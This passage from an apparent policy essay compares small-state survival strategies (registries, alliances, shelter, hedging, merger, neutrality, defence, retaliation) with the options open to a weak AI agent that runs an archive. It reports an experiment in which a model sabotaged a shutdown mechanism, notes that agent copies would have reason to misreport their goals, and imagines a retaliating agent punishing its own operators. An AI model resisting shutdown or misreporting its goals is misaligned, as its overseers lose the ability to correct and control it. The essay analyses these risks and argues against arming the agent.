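| A promise to preserve model weights | A chance that the model will run again | The developer |

The company is the most useful of these today. Qu and colleagues note that agents have trouble opening bank accounts because they lack the identity of a natural person, but a company the operators own can hold an account and sue a rival. But the courts would protect the company, and its owners could replace the agent at any time.

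Identifiers and registries mainly help strangers decide whether to deal with an agent. In Arbel and colleagues' design, a public registry stores a digital key for each registered entity, and anyone can check within milliseconds whether an agent may, for example, spend up to 10,000 dollars. Web browsers already check the identity of websites similarly. In that system, whoever decides which credentials to trust has a lot of power. After intruders issued false certificates through the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011, browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

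Leibo and colleagues compare losing a registration to medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender. Other agents would refuse to deal with an agent that lost its registration, and model providers could refuse to serve it. A rival could persuade the registrar to remove the archive agent instead of attacking its servers. A weak agent's operators would therefore want a right of appeal.

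Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Arbel and colleagues report that one reason was the safety risk from models that try to avoid shutdown. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when researchers told them that the machine being shut down held their only copy and that they would never run again. Preserving weights might therefore make some systems less likely to resist.

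Arbel and colleagues point out, however, that such a promise works only if the thing preserved shares the system's goal. The archive agent's goal is in its instructions and memory, which the weights do not include, so the agent would be gone even if Anthropic kept its promise.

### How many members is one agent?

An order that gives its members votes has to decide how to count those members. Suppose 199 parties have one vote each and an agent joins. If every copy is a member, an agent with a thousand copies has 1,000 of the 1,199 votes. Even 200 copies would be a majority, and they would cost 2,000 dollars a day at the archive's prices.

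The archive agent doesn't have the resources to do that, but each of its rivals has the equivalent of ten thousand servers and could run ten thousand copies. Counting copies would therefore give more votes to agents with more computing power. Small states have benefited from the opposite rule in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote regardless of size and Tuvalu's counts as much as India's.

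Counting the whole lineage as one member would suit a weak agent better, but then someone must decide when a changed copy has left. Suppose two of the archive agent's ten copies spend a year working for a new customer, with new instructions, and begin to prioritise the customer's files over the archive. It is unclear whether they are still bound by a truce the agent made earlier, or owe a share of its debts. If copies can leave easily, a lineage can split to gain a second vote or disown a copy that owes damages, but if leaving is hard, the original agent may have to answer for copies it no longer controls.

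States have faced this problem too. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its UN seat without serious objection. Serbia and Montenegro claimed Yugoslavia's seat in the same way, but the UN rejected the claim, and they joined as a new member in 2000. In both cases the outcome depended on whether the existing members accepted the claim.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI system's action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does will not deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied when either of them succeeds, punishing only one is useless, because she can pass her money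 to the other.

By this test, ten copies count as one agent if they all want the archive online, and as ten if each wants to keep its own instance running. But outsiders cannot reliably identify the copies' goals, and the copies would have reason to misreport them.

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. AI systems need money and computing power to do anything, so the system holding the certificate would have reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would lose their assets and fail. Each surviving A-corp should come to behave like a single agent, however many copies it contained, and no one would have to read the systems' goals. The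 registry this requires does not exist yet, so this is a prediction from incentives and competition.

The A-corp would make debts and contracts easier to assign, but it would not settle how to allocate votes. Registering a hundred A-corps might be almost as easy as making a hundred copies, so a system that gave each A-corp a vote would have to identify and count their owners.

An A-corp can also be captured. If its AI manager gives broad control to another system that misuses it, the manager has no legal recourse, because only actions signed with the certificate count in law. A rival that stole the certificate could presumably exploit the same rule, and only the human owners could complain. Kuwait's government, by contrast, kept its recognition after Iraq drove it out.

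### How an order might begin

The first members of an order can accept one another without an existing member to admit them. By making an agreement, they already treat each other as able to make one. The United Nations began in 1945 with 51 founding members, which set the conditions for later applicants. Five of the founders kept a veto over admissions.

An order that included agents could build on existing legal persons, such as AI companies, cloud hosts, banks and governments, which could agree to honour one another's agent registrations. US states came to let one another's corporations do business in a similar way, and Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could do the same for A-corps. They doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, since a money launderer does not want to know who the other party is. They would eventually require agents to register and businesses to check their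 registration.

The founders would gain protection from impostors, someone to claim damages from, and easier dealings with strangers. They might also gain some safety from each other. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a founding bargain between humans and advanced AI systems, and argues that the AI systems would keep to it partly because it protected them from one another. Each system would have an inalienable right to own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. Giving the archive agent this right would prevent its operators from ending it when they chose, and protecting it from its rivals does not justify that.

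The founders could get most of their gains without giving a weak agent any rights of its own. For example, they could register the archive agent as its operators' property and still know whom to sue.

The two rivals would have more reason to grant the agent independent standing if control of it were a cause of conflict between them. In 1839 five great powers recognised Belgium as an independent and neutral state, partly because none of them wanted another to control it. The two rivals might likewise agree that neither would take over the agent, but they could write that into a contract with its operators without recognising the agent.

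## Testing strategies that rely on stronger parties

A contract in which both rivals promised to leave the archive agent alone would protect it only while both kept their word. Small states have the same problem with treaties, so many of them look for a stronger party that will help if a promise is broken. The help they get depends on why the stronger party wants a weak partner, and that reason is often different when the partner is a program.

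### Alliance

Britain and France promised in 1939 to defend Poland. Germany invaded on 1 September, and both declared war two days later, as promised, but neither had an army within reach of Poland, and France made only a brief advance into Germany. The Soviet Union invaded from the east on 17 September, and by early October the last Polish units had surrendered and the country was occupied.

An alliance protects a weak party only if the ally has a reason to care, can act in time, can tell when its promise applies and then keeps it. Researchers have mostly studied the last of these conditions. Early work found that allies joined their partners in war only about 25 per cent of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and many don't require anyone to fight. They compared what allies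 did before 1945 with what each treaty required, and found that allies kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time.

*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a fulfilment rate of 50 per cent, with a sharp difference between the periods before and after 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) put the rate for defence pacts alone at 41 per cent. Its figures imply that allies kept 36 of 59 defence promises before 1945 and only 6 of 43 afterwards. The newest estimate is higher, with *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) concluding that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, but a few closely related cases account for much of the fall among alliances with many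 members.

All these rates probably understate how useful alliances are, because an alliance that deters every attack never enters the count. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are firm and 20 are hollow, and attackers can partly tell them apart, so they test 4 of the firm ones and 10 of the hollow ones. Allies would then keep 4 of 14 promises, or 29 per cent, although four-fifths of the alliances were firm. Storm finds that wars tested only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period.

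Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's measure also excludes help short of war. An ally counts as having taken part only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 in battle. In 1958 the United States sent warships and missiles to help Taiwan in a crisis over its offshore islands but did not join the fighting, so by this measure it failed its ally. An agent's protector would mostly provide this lesser kind of help, such as spare servers or a lawyer.

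A rival deciding whether to attack will consider how reliable the protector is. If seizing the archive's ten servers would save the rival a year's rent, 36,500 dollars, and a response from the protector would cost it 100,000, the attack pays only if the rival thinks a response is less than 36.5 per cent likely. A protector as reliable as the allies in Leeds and colleagues' data would deter it, but one that kept six promises in 43 would not. The rates for states don't show how reliable a company would be, and the closest guide may be the research on which states break their word. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) finds that major powers and non-democracies violate treaties more often, and that changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predict violations. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, reports a study that gives more weight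 to strategic circumstances and opportunities to renege than to domestic institutions. Either finding should worry an agent whose protector is a large company that may get new owners next year.

### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) describes two fears that states have about their allies: abandonment, where an ally may not come to their aid, and entrapment, where an ally may drag them into a war over interests they don't share. Moving closer to an ally reduces the risk of abandonment but increases the risk of entrapment. A firm promise from a protector does more to deter an enemy, but a vague one gives the protector more influence over its ally, which has to behave well to be sure of help.

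The archive agent has much more reason to fear abandonment. A protector loses little if ten servers go offline, and it can tell itself that the operators have a backup. Protectors may still worry about entrapment, although RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an emboldened ally drew the United States into a war. (Britain may have been entrapped in 1854, when it entered the Crimean War without a treaty obliging it to defend the Ottoman Empire.) The agent's operators could reassure a protector by showing that the agent's instructions forbid retaliation. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies often manage both fears by calming the crisis themselves, for instance by offering the adversary an incentive to negotiate. The operators could do this too, perhaps by giving a hostile rival free use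 of the catalogue.

Snyder's model assumes there is no time to form an alliance once a war has begun. He thinks this has been true only since about 1870, because wars were slower before then and states had less need to find allies in peacetime. An attack that takes 50 minutes leaves no time to find an ally, so the agent's protector must have agreed to help and prepared its response long before the attack begins.

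But forming an alliance can itself provoke a preventive attack, because it shifts the balance of power. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, argue that this rarely happens because allies can appease the common enemy with concessions. They add that such bargains are possible only if the alliance has limited power or takes effect slowly. A protector with a thousand spare servers could multiply the agent's strength overnight, so its help would be neither limited nor slow. It would be safer for the protector to promise only ten replacement servers and tell the agent's rivals about the limit.

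### Would readable code make a promise firmer?

A protector could write its promise as a program that releases ten servers whenever an outside monitor reports the archive down and the operators confirm that they did not switch it off. The operators could read the program, and attestation could show that it was running. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a similar possibility, in which powerful AIs commit themselves by deploying other agents bound to instructions that anyone can audit.

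This would make some promises firmer. Poland's allies had to decide what to do after the invasion, whereas a program could release servers without a further decision by the protector. But the protector can still replace the program, and Leeds's results suggest that it will be tempted to when its circumstances change. A deposit would help more. If the protector left 2,000 dollars with an independent host and couldn't withdraw it without 30 days' notice, the money would pay for ten servers for 20 days, even if the protector had changed its mind the day before the attack.

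Rivals can read a precise promise and exploit its limits. If the protector's program responds only to the loss of four or more servers, a rival knows that it can take three. States often leave their promises vague, and a rival that can't tell where the limit is has to be more careful. Fixed promises can also conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that several parties may lock in incompatible demands. If the protector's program retaliates against anyone who takes a server, and a rival's program reclaims any server the rival believes it owns, a billing dispute could trigger both programs.

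Speed and the lack of recognition are the main obstacles to an alliance for the archive agent. The agent also has no border to cross, which makes it harder to tell when an ally's promise applies. The operators can partly overcome these problems with a narrow contract that specifies what triggers a response, requires payment in advance and allows only reversible steps. Such a contract is worth having, but it is more like insurance than NATO. A friendly company's general promise to defend the agent would be worth very little.

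### Bandwagoning

Bulgaria joined the Axis in March 1941. The following month, German troops attacked Greece and Yugoslavia from Bulgarian territory, and Bulgaria occupied parts of both countries. It kept its own government and never sent an army to fight the Soviet Union. In September 1944 the Soviet Union declared war on Bulgaria and occupied it, and Bulgaria had to give up the land it had taken from Greece and Yugoslavia.

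Writers on alliances disagree about why states join the stronger side. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) emphasises the hope of gain, which fits Bulgaria well, but a state may also do so out of fear. Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* objects to explaining alignment by relative strength alone, because this neglects several other factors and leads to faulty predictions.

Whatever the motive, the arrangement lasts only while the stronger party prefers a willing partner to a conquered one. Germany would have needed troops and officials to run Bulgaria against its will, and Bulgaria's government could refuse some demands because it controlled an army and police force.

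An agent loses most of this bargaining power, because it has no population and its rivals may be able to copy or rewrite it. Suppose the archive agent joined one of its rivals and asked for 20 dollars a day for its services. If the rival could build an equally good copy for 1,000 dollars, it would recover the cost in 50 days, not counting the copy's running costs. If the rival had access to the original, it could change the agent's instructions instead. An attack would be a crime against the operators, which would discourage the rival, but much less so if the agent had already invited it onto its servers.

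Joining one rival also gives the other a reason to attack, as Bulgaria discovered. The archive agent should not bandwagon if that means giving a rival control. It can keep most of the income by selling the rival a service without giving it access to the servers.

### Shelter

Iceland has no army. The United States agreed in 1951 to defend it and kept a base there for decades. Thorhallsson (2018), in *A small state in world politics*, writes that the United States deserted Iceland twice, by closing the base in 2006 and by refusing financial help in 2008, when Iceland's largest banks had just collapsed. The International Monetary Fund and the other Nordic countries eventually lent Iceland money, but Ireland, which belonged to the European Union and used the euro, got help faster.

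Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, argue that small states need such help at three stages. Before a crisis, shelter makes one less likely, as a good host does for an agent by repairing security flaws and blocking suspicious traffic. During a crisis, a state needs assistance, and an agent may need replacement servers or somebody to freeze its payments. Afterwards, a state needs help to recover, which for the archive means a clean backup and perhaps credit to cover the rent until its customers pay.

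Thorhallsson and Steinsson also divide shelter into political, economic and societal kinds. Political shelter covers defence and diplomatic backing, and economic shelter includes loans and access to markets. Societal shelter, which is less familiar, consists of the ideas, education and technology that a small society gets from larger ones, without which it may stagnate. An agent that runs on an old model and never receives security updates also stagnates, and it becomes easier to attack over time.

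In return, the provider may impose conditions or intrude on the small state's politics, and Thorhallsson and Steinsson count the relationship as shelter only if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. They note that small states have often left or altered such relationships when the benefits ended. A state can leave because it continues to exist throughout the relationship. After the American base closed, Iceland had the same government, citizens and laws as before.

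A protector that hosts the agent has far more power over it than the United States had over Iceland. The agent most needs the host's help when it has to be restored after an attack, which is also the host's best opportunity to rewrite it. Suppose a rival attacks and the host restores the archive agent from the host's own backup. The host chooses which version comes back and could add a line telling the agent to favour the host's products. The outside monitor would still report that the archive was online again.

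Whether shelter is worth this risk depends on how trustworthy the host is. If outsiders would capture an unprotected agent with a chance of 10 per cent a year, and protection reduces this to 2 per cent, the host makes the agent safer only if its own chance of rewriting the agent stays below h, where

1 − 0.98·(1 − h) = 0.10.

This makes h about 8 per cent. The true figure is probably much lower for a reputable company with many customers to lose, and it might be higher for a host that belongs to one of the rivals.

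The operators can reduce the risk by having one company host the agent while they keep the clean backup and the key that authorises changes. A notice period in the contract also gives them back the option to leave, which small states have. The host could still alter the running copies, but the operators could compare them with the backup and restore it.

The difference that most threatens shelter is therefore the host's ability to change the agent's code. Shelter still suits the archive agent better than alliance does, because shelter doesn't require recognition and the protector is already present when an attack begins. The agent has to rent from someone anyway, and it could spend part of its daily surplus of 20 dollars on better terms.

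### Hedging

Cambodia tried to stay out of the war in neighbouring Vietnam. Its leader, Norodom Sihanouk, took aid from both the United States and China in the 1950s. As the war grew, he renounced American aid in 1963 and let North Vietnamese forces use bases and supply routes in the border areas. The United States began secretly bombing those areas in 1969. Sihanouk's own generals and ministers overthrew him in March 1970, and American and South Vietnamese troops crossed the border within weeks. Hedging had kept most of the country at peace for about fifteen years before both sides fought over it.

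A position between rivals protects a weak party when each rival would rather leave it alone than fight for it, but is fatal when each expects the other to seize it first. The second case may help explain why Fazal found buffer states more likely to die. A simple game shows how the same position can have either effect. Each rival chooses to leave the weak party alone or seize it, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is this rival's payoff and the second is the other's.

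| | The other leaves it alone | The other seizes it |
|---|---|---|
| **This rival leaves it alone** | 8, 8 | −10, 6 |
| **This rival seizes it** | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Both rivals do best if both hold back. But a rival that holds back while the other seizes the buffer ends up with a hostile neighbour at its border, which is the worst result for it. If it thinks the other will seize with probability p, leaving the weak party alone is worth

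8(1 − p) − 10p = 8 − 18p,

and seizing is worth

6(1 − p) − 4p = 6 − 10p.

Leaving the weak party alone is better for a rival only while p is below 25 per cent. At 20 per cent, leaving it alone is worth 4.4 and seizing it is worth 4. At 30 per cent, the values are 2.6 and 3, so even a rival that wants nothing from the weak party will attack it. The rivals' strength and aims are the same in both cases, so a rumour would be enough to move a rival from one to the other.

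A hedging state therefore has to keep each rival confident that the other is not about to take it over. Cambodia lost that confidence when it tolerated North Vietnamese bases. Collecting promises from everybody doesn't restore it. In a thesis on whether more allies improve deterrence, Huang describes how shallow or conditional pledges emboldened Berlin because they showed that no ally was both willing and able to intervene.

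The problem is worse for an agent whose code others can change. A rival can see foreign troops in a neighbouring country, but it may not notice that the other rival has rewritten the archive agent. A rival that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this is about to happen is already above the threshold. The operators could give both rivals the same contract and the same right to inspect the servers, so that neither has to guess what the other has been allowed to do.

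Copying changes the game most. Two rivals cannot both hold the same piece of territory, but each can hold a copy of the archive and of the agent that runs it. Suppose each rival has a reserve copy worth 7 to it whatever happens to the original. A rival that holds back now gets 7 instead of −10 if the other seizes the original. Holding back is worth at least 7 and seizing at most 6, so neither rival has a reason to seize the original, however suspicious it is of the other.

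The fear of losing the buffer also gave each rival a reason to defend it. Without a copy, a rival's payoff fell from 8 to −10 if the other took the buffer, so it would have given up as much as 18 to prevent this. With a copy, its payoff falls only from 8 to 7, so it would give up no more than 1. Neither rival now needs to keep the agent from the other or protect the original. If a vandal deleted all ten servers, both rivals would start their copies and do nothing else.

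How far this applies depends on what the rivals value. They can easily copy public files, but they can't both have the archive's web address, its exclusive contracts or its users' trust. If they want those, the original game applies again. A rival with a copy of the agent can also rehearse against it, so the operators would do better to publish the files and keep the agent's instructions and memory private.

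Hedging is therefore easy for the archive agent and worth doing. It can serve both rivals on equal terms and make its files freely available, which removes much of the reason to fight over it. But hedging alone leaves it without a protector, and sharing the files widely does much less for a lineage whose goal is to keep its own copies running rather than to keep the archive online.

### Merger

Scotland and England formed a single state in 1707. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the House of Commons, about 8 per cent, though it had roughly a sixth of the population. The terms also protected its courts and its Presbyterian church. Five years later, the joint parliament restored landowners' right to choose parish ministers, and Scotland had too few members to stop it. Many Scots regarded the change as a breach of the union.

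Dai (2008) suggests in *trade or merge?* that software agents could avoid this kind of trouble. Two agents would build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then hand it everything they owned. They would need to check the new agent only once, while building it, whereas when companies merge, somebody has to keep checking that managers act for the owners. Dai thinks checking an agent during construction would be much easier than verifying what an existing agent is running.

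A bounded goal can be met in such a merger even if it has little weight. Suppose the joint agent controls one rival's ten thousand servers and the archive agent's ten. The archive's goal scores 1 if it has ten servers and 0 otherwise, while the rival's goal gains 1/10,010 from every server it uses. If w is the weight on the archive's goal, giving the archive ten servers adds w to the total and subtracts (1 − w)·10/10,010. The joint agent therefore keeps the archive online whenever w is above 1/1,002, or about 0.1 per cent. This threshold is almost exactly the archive agent's share of the servers. If the archive agent instead wanted as many servers as possible, and valued each one as the rival does, it would get none at any weight below one half.

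A weight that small leaves no margin, and it may change. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights are generally inefficient when the parties have different beliefs about the world. To follow a plan that no alternative would improve on for both parties by their own estimates, the joint agent must judge each party's interests by that party's beliefs and give more weight over time to whichever party predicted events better. Both can agree to this in advance, as two people who disagree can agree on a bet.

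Suppose the archive agent starts with a weight of 10 per cent, and something happens that it had thought 80 per cent likely and the rival only 40 per cent. The weights are now in the ratio 0.1 × 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.4, so the archive agent's rises to about 18 per cent. If the forecasts had been reversed, it would have fallen to about 5 per cent. An agent whose starting weight was only its share of the servers could lose the archive after a single bad forecast, and a rival with a thousand times its computing power will probably forecast better.

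A weak party should demand a guarantee for the archive, such as ten servers and 99 days online in every 100, as well as a share of the joint goal. The guarantee gives up some of the benefit of betting on different beliefs, but it protects the archive from a run of bad forecasts. The operators should also be able to read the joint program before they hand anything over, and to transfer the servers in stages so that they can stop if the other side cheats.

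These demands help only if the joint agent stays as its builders made it, but whoever hosts it can change its code afterwards. Dai's single check also requires a program that the parties can verify, and nobody can yet verify an agent based on a large language model. Scotland's guarantees were weak as well, but the Scots still existed and regained their own parliament in 1999. If two agents hand everything to a third and shut down, neither can ask for the old arrangement back unless the operators have kept a backup.

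Merging is also difficult because the agent answers to people. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to humans in a different way. If the archive's operators can stop the joint agent, the rival's owners have put their ten thousand servers at the operators' mercy. If the operators can't, their agent has given up their right to stop it, which it was never entitled to do.

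Only the operators and the rival's owners can settle this, and a contract between them to run the archive together would be simpler than a joint goal. The archive agent has less to lose from such a deal than a state does, because it has no preference about who runs the archive. For such an agent, a merger is acceptable if the operators negotiate it, keep a backup and can withdraw the archive. Without a right to withdraw, the merger amounts to surrender to whoever controls the joint agent's code.

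## Testing strategies that rely on the agent's own means

Protectors can leave, and a host can rewrite the agent it shelters, so a weak party has reason to ask how well it can protect itself alone. It can stay out of its rivals' conflicts, make itself hard to attack, threaten to retaliate, become too useful to lose, or hide.

### Neutrality

In August 1914 Switzerland and Belgium were both neutral countries between France and Germany, and each called up roughly 200,000 soldiers. Germany demanded passage through Belgium on 2 August, invaded two days later, and occupied most of the country for four years, while no army invaded Switzerland.

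Vaicekauskaitė notes that a neutral state should be ready to defend its own territory as well as stay out of other states' wars. Other states care about this because a neutral that can't keep one side's army out endangers the other side. In its ultimatum, Germany claimed that French troops were about to march through Belgium. The claim was false, but Belgium couldn't disprove it by showing good faith, because it concerned what France would do. Belgium also had a flat route around the French border forts, while the Swiss mountains gave neither side a quick way to the other's capital.

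Neutrality seems to work when neither rival needs to pass through the neutral party and each believes the neutral party can keep the other out. Finland and Sweden evidently came to doubt that neutrality was enough. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although Russia had attacked neither.

A server can also be a route to a target, as an unrelated customer's server was in the attack on Hugging Face. If both rivals' staff download files from the archive, an intruder who controlled it could use it to reach either rival. Each rival would then have reason to seize or block the archive before the other could exploit it.

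The archive agent can offer more evidence that it serves neither side than a government can. Its operators could publish one price list, log every request, and let an auditor whom both rivals trust inspect a random sample. If the agent secretly favoured one rival in 1 per cent of requests, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case. The auditor would still have to recognise it, which is hard if the agent only left one document out of a long list of results.

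Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. The United States was neutral until 1917 and let both sides buy its arms, but the British navy controlled the Atlantic, so in practice only the Allies could collect them. An archive open to both rivals helps whichever can make more use of its files.

The agent can promise much less about what other people will do with its servers. Even with attestation, it can't guarantee that a host won't hand the machines to one side, and it has no army to keep anyone out. Neutrality is still worth having, because the archive agent gives up almost nothing by staying neutral and the archive gains nothing from either rival's defeat. Its neutrality would be more believable if the operators rented only from hosts with no stake in the rivalry. Neutrality won't stop a rival that wants the servers themselves or wants to reach other systems through them.

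### Costly defence

Germany drew up plans to invade Switzerland in the summer of 1940. The Swiss army moved most of its troops into the Alps, left the lowland cities lightly defended, and prepared to blow up the railway tunnels that linked Germany with Italy, so an invader who took the cities would still have lost the tunnels. Germany never attacked, though historians disagree about how much the army had to do with it, since Switzerland also kept trading with Germany and providing it with financial services.

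A small state's defences can deter an attacker if the attacker would lose more by conquering the country than it would gain. This also depends on the attacker having to overcome each country's defences separately. For example, breaking the Belgian forts at Liège in 1914 did not help Germany get an army over the Alps.

With software, an attacker can pay once and use the result many times. Let F be the cost of finding a way in, c the cost of each further use, and v the value of each target. Attacking n identical agents pays if

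n·v > F + n·c.

Suppose F is $1,000,000, v is $5,000 and c is close to zero. An attacker who breaks into a single agent loses about $995,000, so no agent is worth attacking on its own. If the same attack works on 1,000 identical agents, the cost falls to about $1,000 per agent and the attacker makes a profit of about $4 million. The attack becomes profitable at just over 200 agents.

Some attackers don't even have to find the flaw themselves. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries by exploiting a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and failed to keep secret. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. In June a second worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw.

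The table compares two ways of protecting the 1,000 agents.

| Arrangement | Cost of finding a way in | Agents it opens | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared design | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $4,000,000 |
| One shared design, twice as hard to break | $2,000,000 | 1,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Ten unrelated designs | $1,000,000 per design | 100 per design | −$500,000 per design |

The attack stays profitable unless the shared design becomes more than five times as hard to break. With ten unrelated designs, every attack loses money even though no design is harder to break. Variety among agents therefore matters more than the strength of any one agent.

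The archive agent can't decide which designs others use, but it can use a different one. If nobody else uses its design, an ordinary thief will break in only when doing so costs less than 5,000 dollars. An unusual design of middling quality may then be safer than an excellent one that a thousand others share. A rival that wants this particular archive would pay more, up to the 36,500 dollars a year it could save in rent by taking the ten servers.

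Variety has limits. Fewer people look for flaws to fix in unusual software, and designs that seem different may share parts, most obviously the language model. Variety would also stop helping if finding flaws cost less than 5,000 dollars per design, because an attacker could then afford a separate way into every agent. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's agents may be lowering that cost.

Quick warnings protect even identical agents. Suppose an attacker can break into 50 agents a day, and the first victim's report leads all the others to fix the flaw within three days. The attacker then breaks into 150 agents and takes 750,000 dollars, which is less than it spent.

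Making an agent hard to attack is a good use of its operators' time. They should combine well-maintained components in an uncommon way, spread them over several hosts and install security patches immediately. This should keep out most thieves, but it does not protect the agent from a host that already controls the machines.

### Retaliation

A state that can't stop an invasion may still be able to punish the invader. The French air force officer Pierre-Marie Gallois developed this idea in the late 1950s, as France prepared to build nuclear weapons. France could never match the Soviet arsenal, but Gallois argued that it only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth.

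According to Kirkus Reviews, Gallois held that two nuclear powers are stuck with the status quo even if one is much better armed. He defined dissuasion, his term for deterrence, as the value of the weapons multiplied by the intention to use them. In a simple version, let G be what the attacker gains from conquest, D the damage the victim can do in reply, and r the chance that it does so. Attacking is a bad bargain if

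r·D > G.

This condition doesn't depend on the attacker's strength. If France was worth 100 to the Soviet Union and French weapons could do 300 of damage, a one in two chance of retaliation would have been enough to deter an attack. Fried, in an account of French doctrine for the Hudson Institute, writes that this argument gave a small independent nuclear force its intellectual legitimacy.

The Kirkus reviewer objected that Gallois's strategy requires a permanent game of poker. A French reply would probably have led to the destruction of France, so Soviet leaders might have doubted that it would come. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter raised a more practical objection in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He listed Gallois among the many people who thought that nuclear weapons on both sides made war nearly obsolete, and replied that deterrence has stringent requirements. For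 instance, the weapons have to survive the first attack, receive the order, reach the enemy and get past its defences. If a reply has to meet six such requirements, with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each, r is 53 per cent and the French deterrent in the example holds. At 80 per cent each, r is 26 per cent and the deterrent fails. France's first nuclear force consisted of bombers at known airfields, but in the early 1970s France began to put missiles on submarines.

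A weak party therefore needs at least three things, and the archive agent is badly placed on all of them:

- A surviving means of reply. A rival that took over all ten servers within an hour would probably also take over whatever the agent had prepared there, and a stored backup can't act.
- A known attacker. It took nine days to connect OpenAI's agents with the attack on Hugging Face. One rival could also disguise its attack as the other's and leave the agent to punish the wrong party.
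- Something the attacker fears to lose. A rival can restore deleted software from its own backups, so the damage may not last.

The agent's one advantage is that a rival would gain very little by taking its servers. At the archive's prices, running ten thousand servers costs a rival 100,000 dollars a day. A 50 per cent chance of losing one day's use of them would be an expected loss of 50,000 dollars, more than the 36,500 dollars the rival could save in a year by taking the agent's servers.

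But the ability to retaliate gives the rival a new reason to attack. Suppose that attacking would cost the rival 60,000 dollars in effort and legal risk, so it leaves a harmless agent alone. The operators then give the agent the means to do 1 million dollars of damage. The rival thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the agent will one day use it without cause, because of an error or because someone has rewritten it. Attacking first would now save the rival 36,500 dollars in rent and remove an expected loss of 250,000. It pays if

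36,500 + 250,000 > 60,000 + r·1,000,000,

which is true whenever r is below about 23 per cent. Unless the agent can make a reply fairly likely, the weapon brings on an attack that would not otherwise have happened. A passage on nuclear strategy that the blog Isegoria reproduces makes a similar point about bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground. An insecure force of this kind makes its owner "jumpy", and this gives the enemy grounds to be jumpy too.

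The most dangerous time is before the weapon is ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate them, citing Cold War precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Superintelligence Strategy* is about great powers, but ten rented servers are much easier to sabotage than a national programme.

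France also had cities to lose, which gave it reason to be careful. An agent with no population of its own to lose has less reason to hold back, so its threat may be more believable and more alarming.

Rivals would object to an agent armed in this way, and hosts would close its account. In most countries, its operators would probably be breaking the law. An agent that punishes whoever shuts it down might also punish its own operators for doing so. The archive agent should therefore have no means of retaliation. Its operators can sue an attacker, which is slow but gives nobody a reason to strike first.

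### Usefulness

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Some people think this "silicon shield" protects the island from China. Domino Theory's *Is the Silicon Shield Real* divides the argument into two claims, that China would fear for its own chip supply and that the United States and others might intervene to secure theirs.

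The shield depends on how long it would take to make the chips elsewhere. Stimson describes an industry of more than 300 companies that covers every stage from design to testing and is hard to reproduce without the same equipment and skilled workers. William Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, told Taiwan News that Taiwan's engineering talent and production are "not replicable at scale anywhere else".

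The Trump administration nevertheless wants domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, is investing 265 billion dollars in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). Only one of its six planned plants there was operating in May 2026. Skill is harder to move than machines, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Arizona site depends on around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and other staff.

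Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that other countries would send troops just for chips. According to NOWnews, he told interviewers that TSMC dislikes being compared to a shield because a shield is usually the first thing an attacker hits. He thinks that in an extreme case the United States might destroy TSMC's plants in Taiwan if China invaded. Taiwan doesn't seem to be relying on chips alone. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes drone swarms as another part of Taiwan's effort to deter Beijing.

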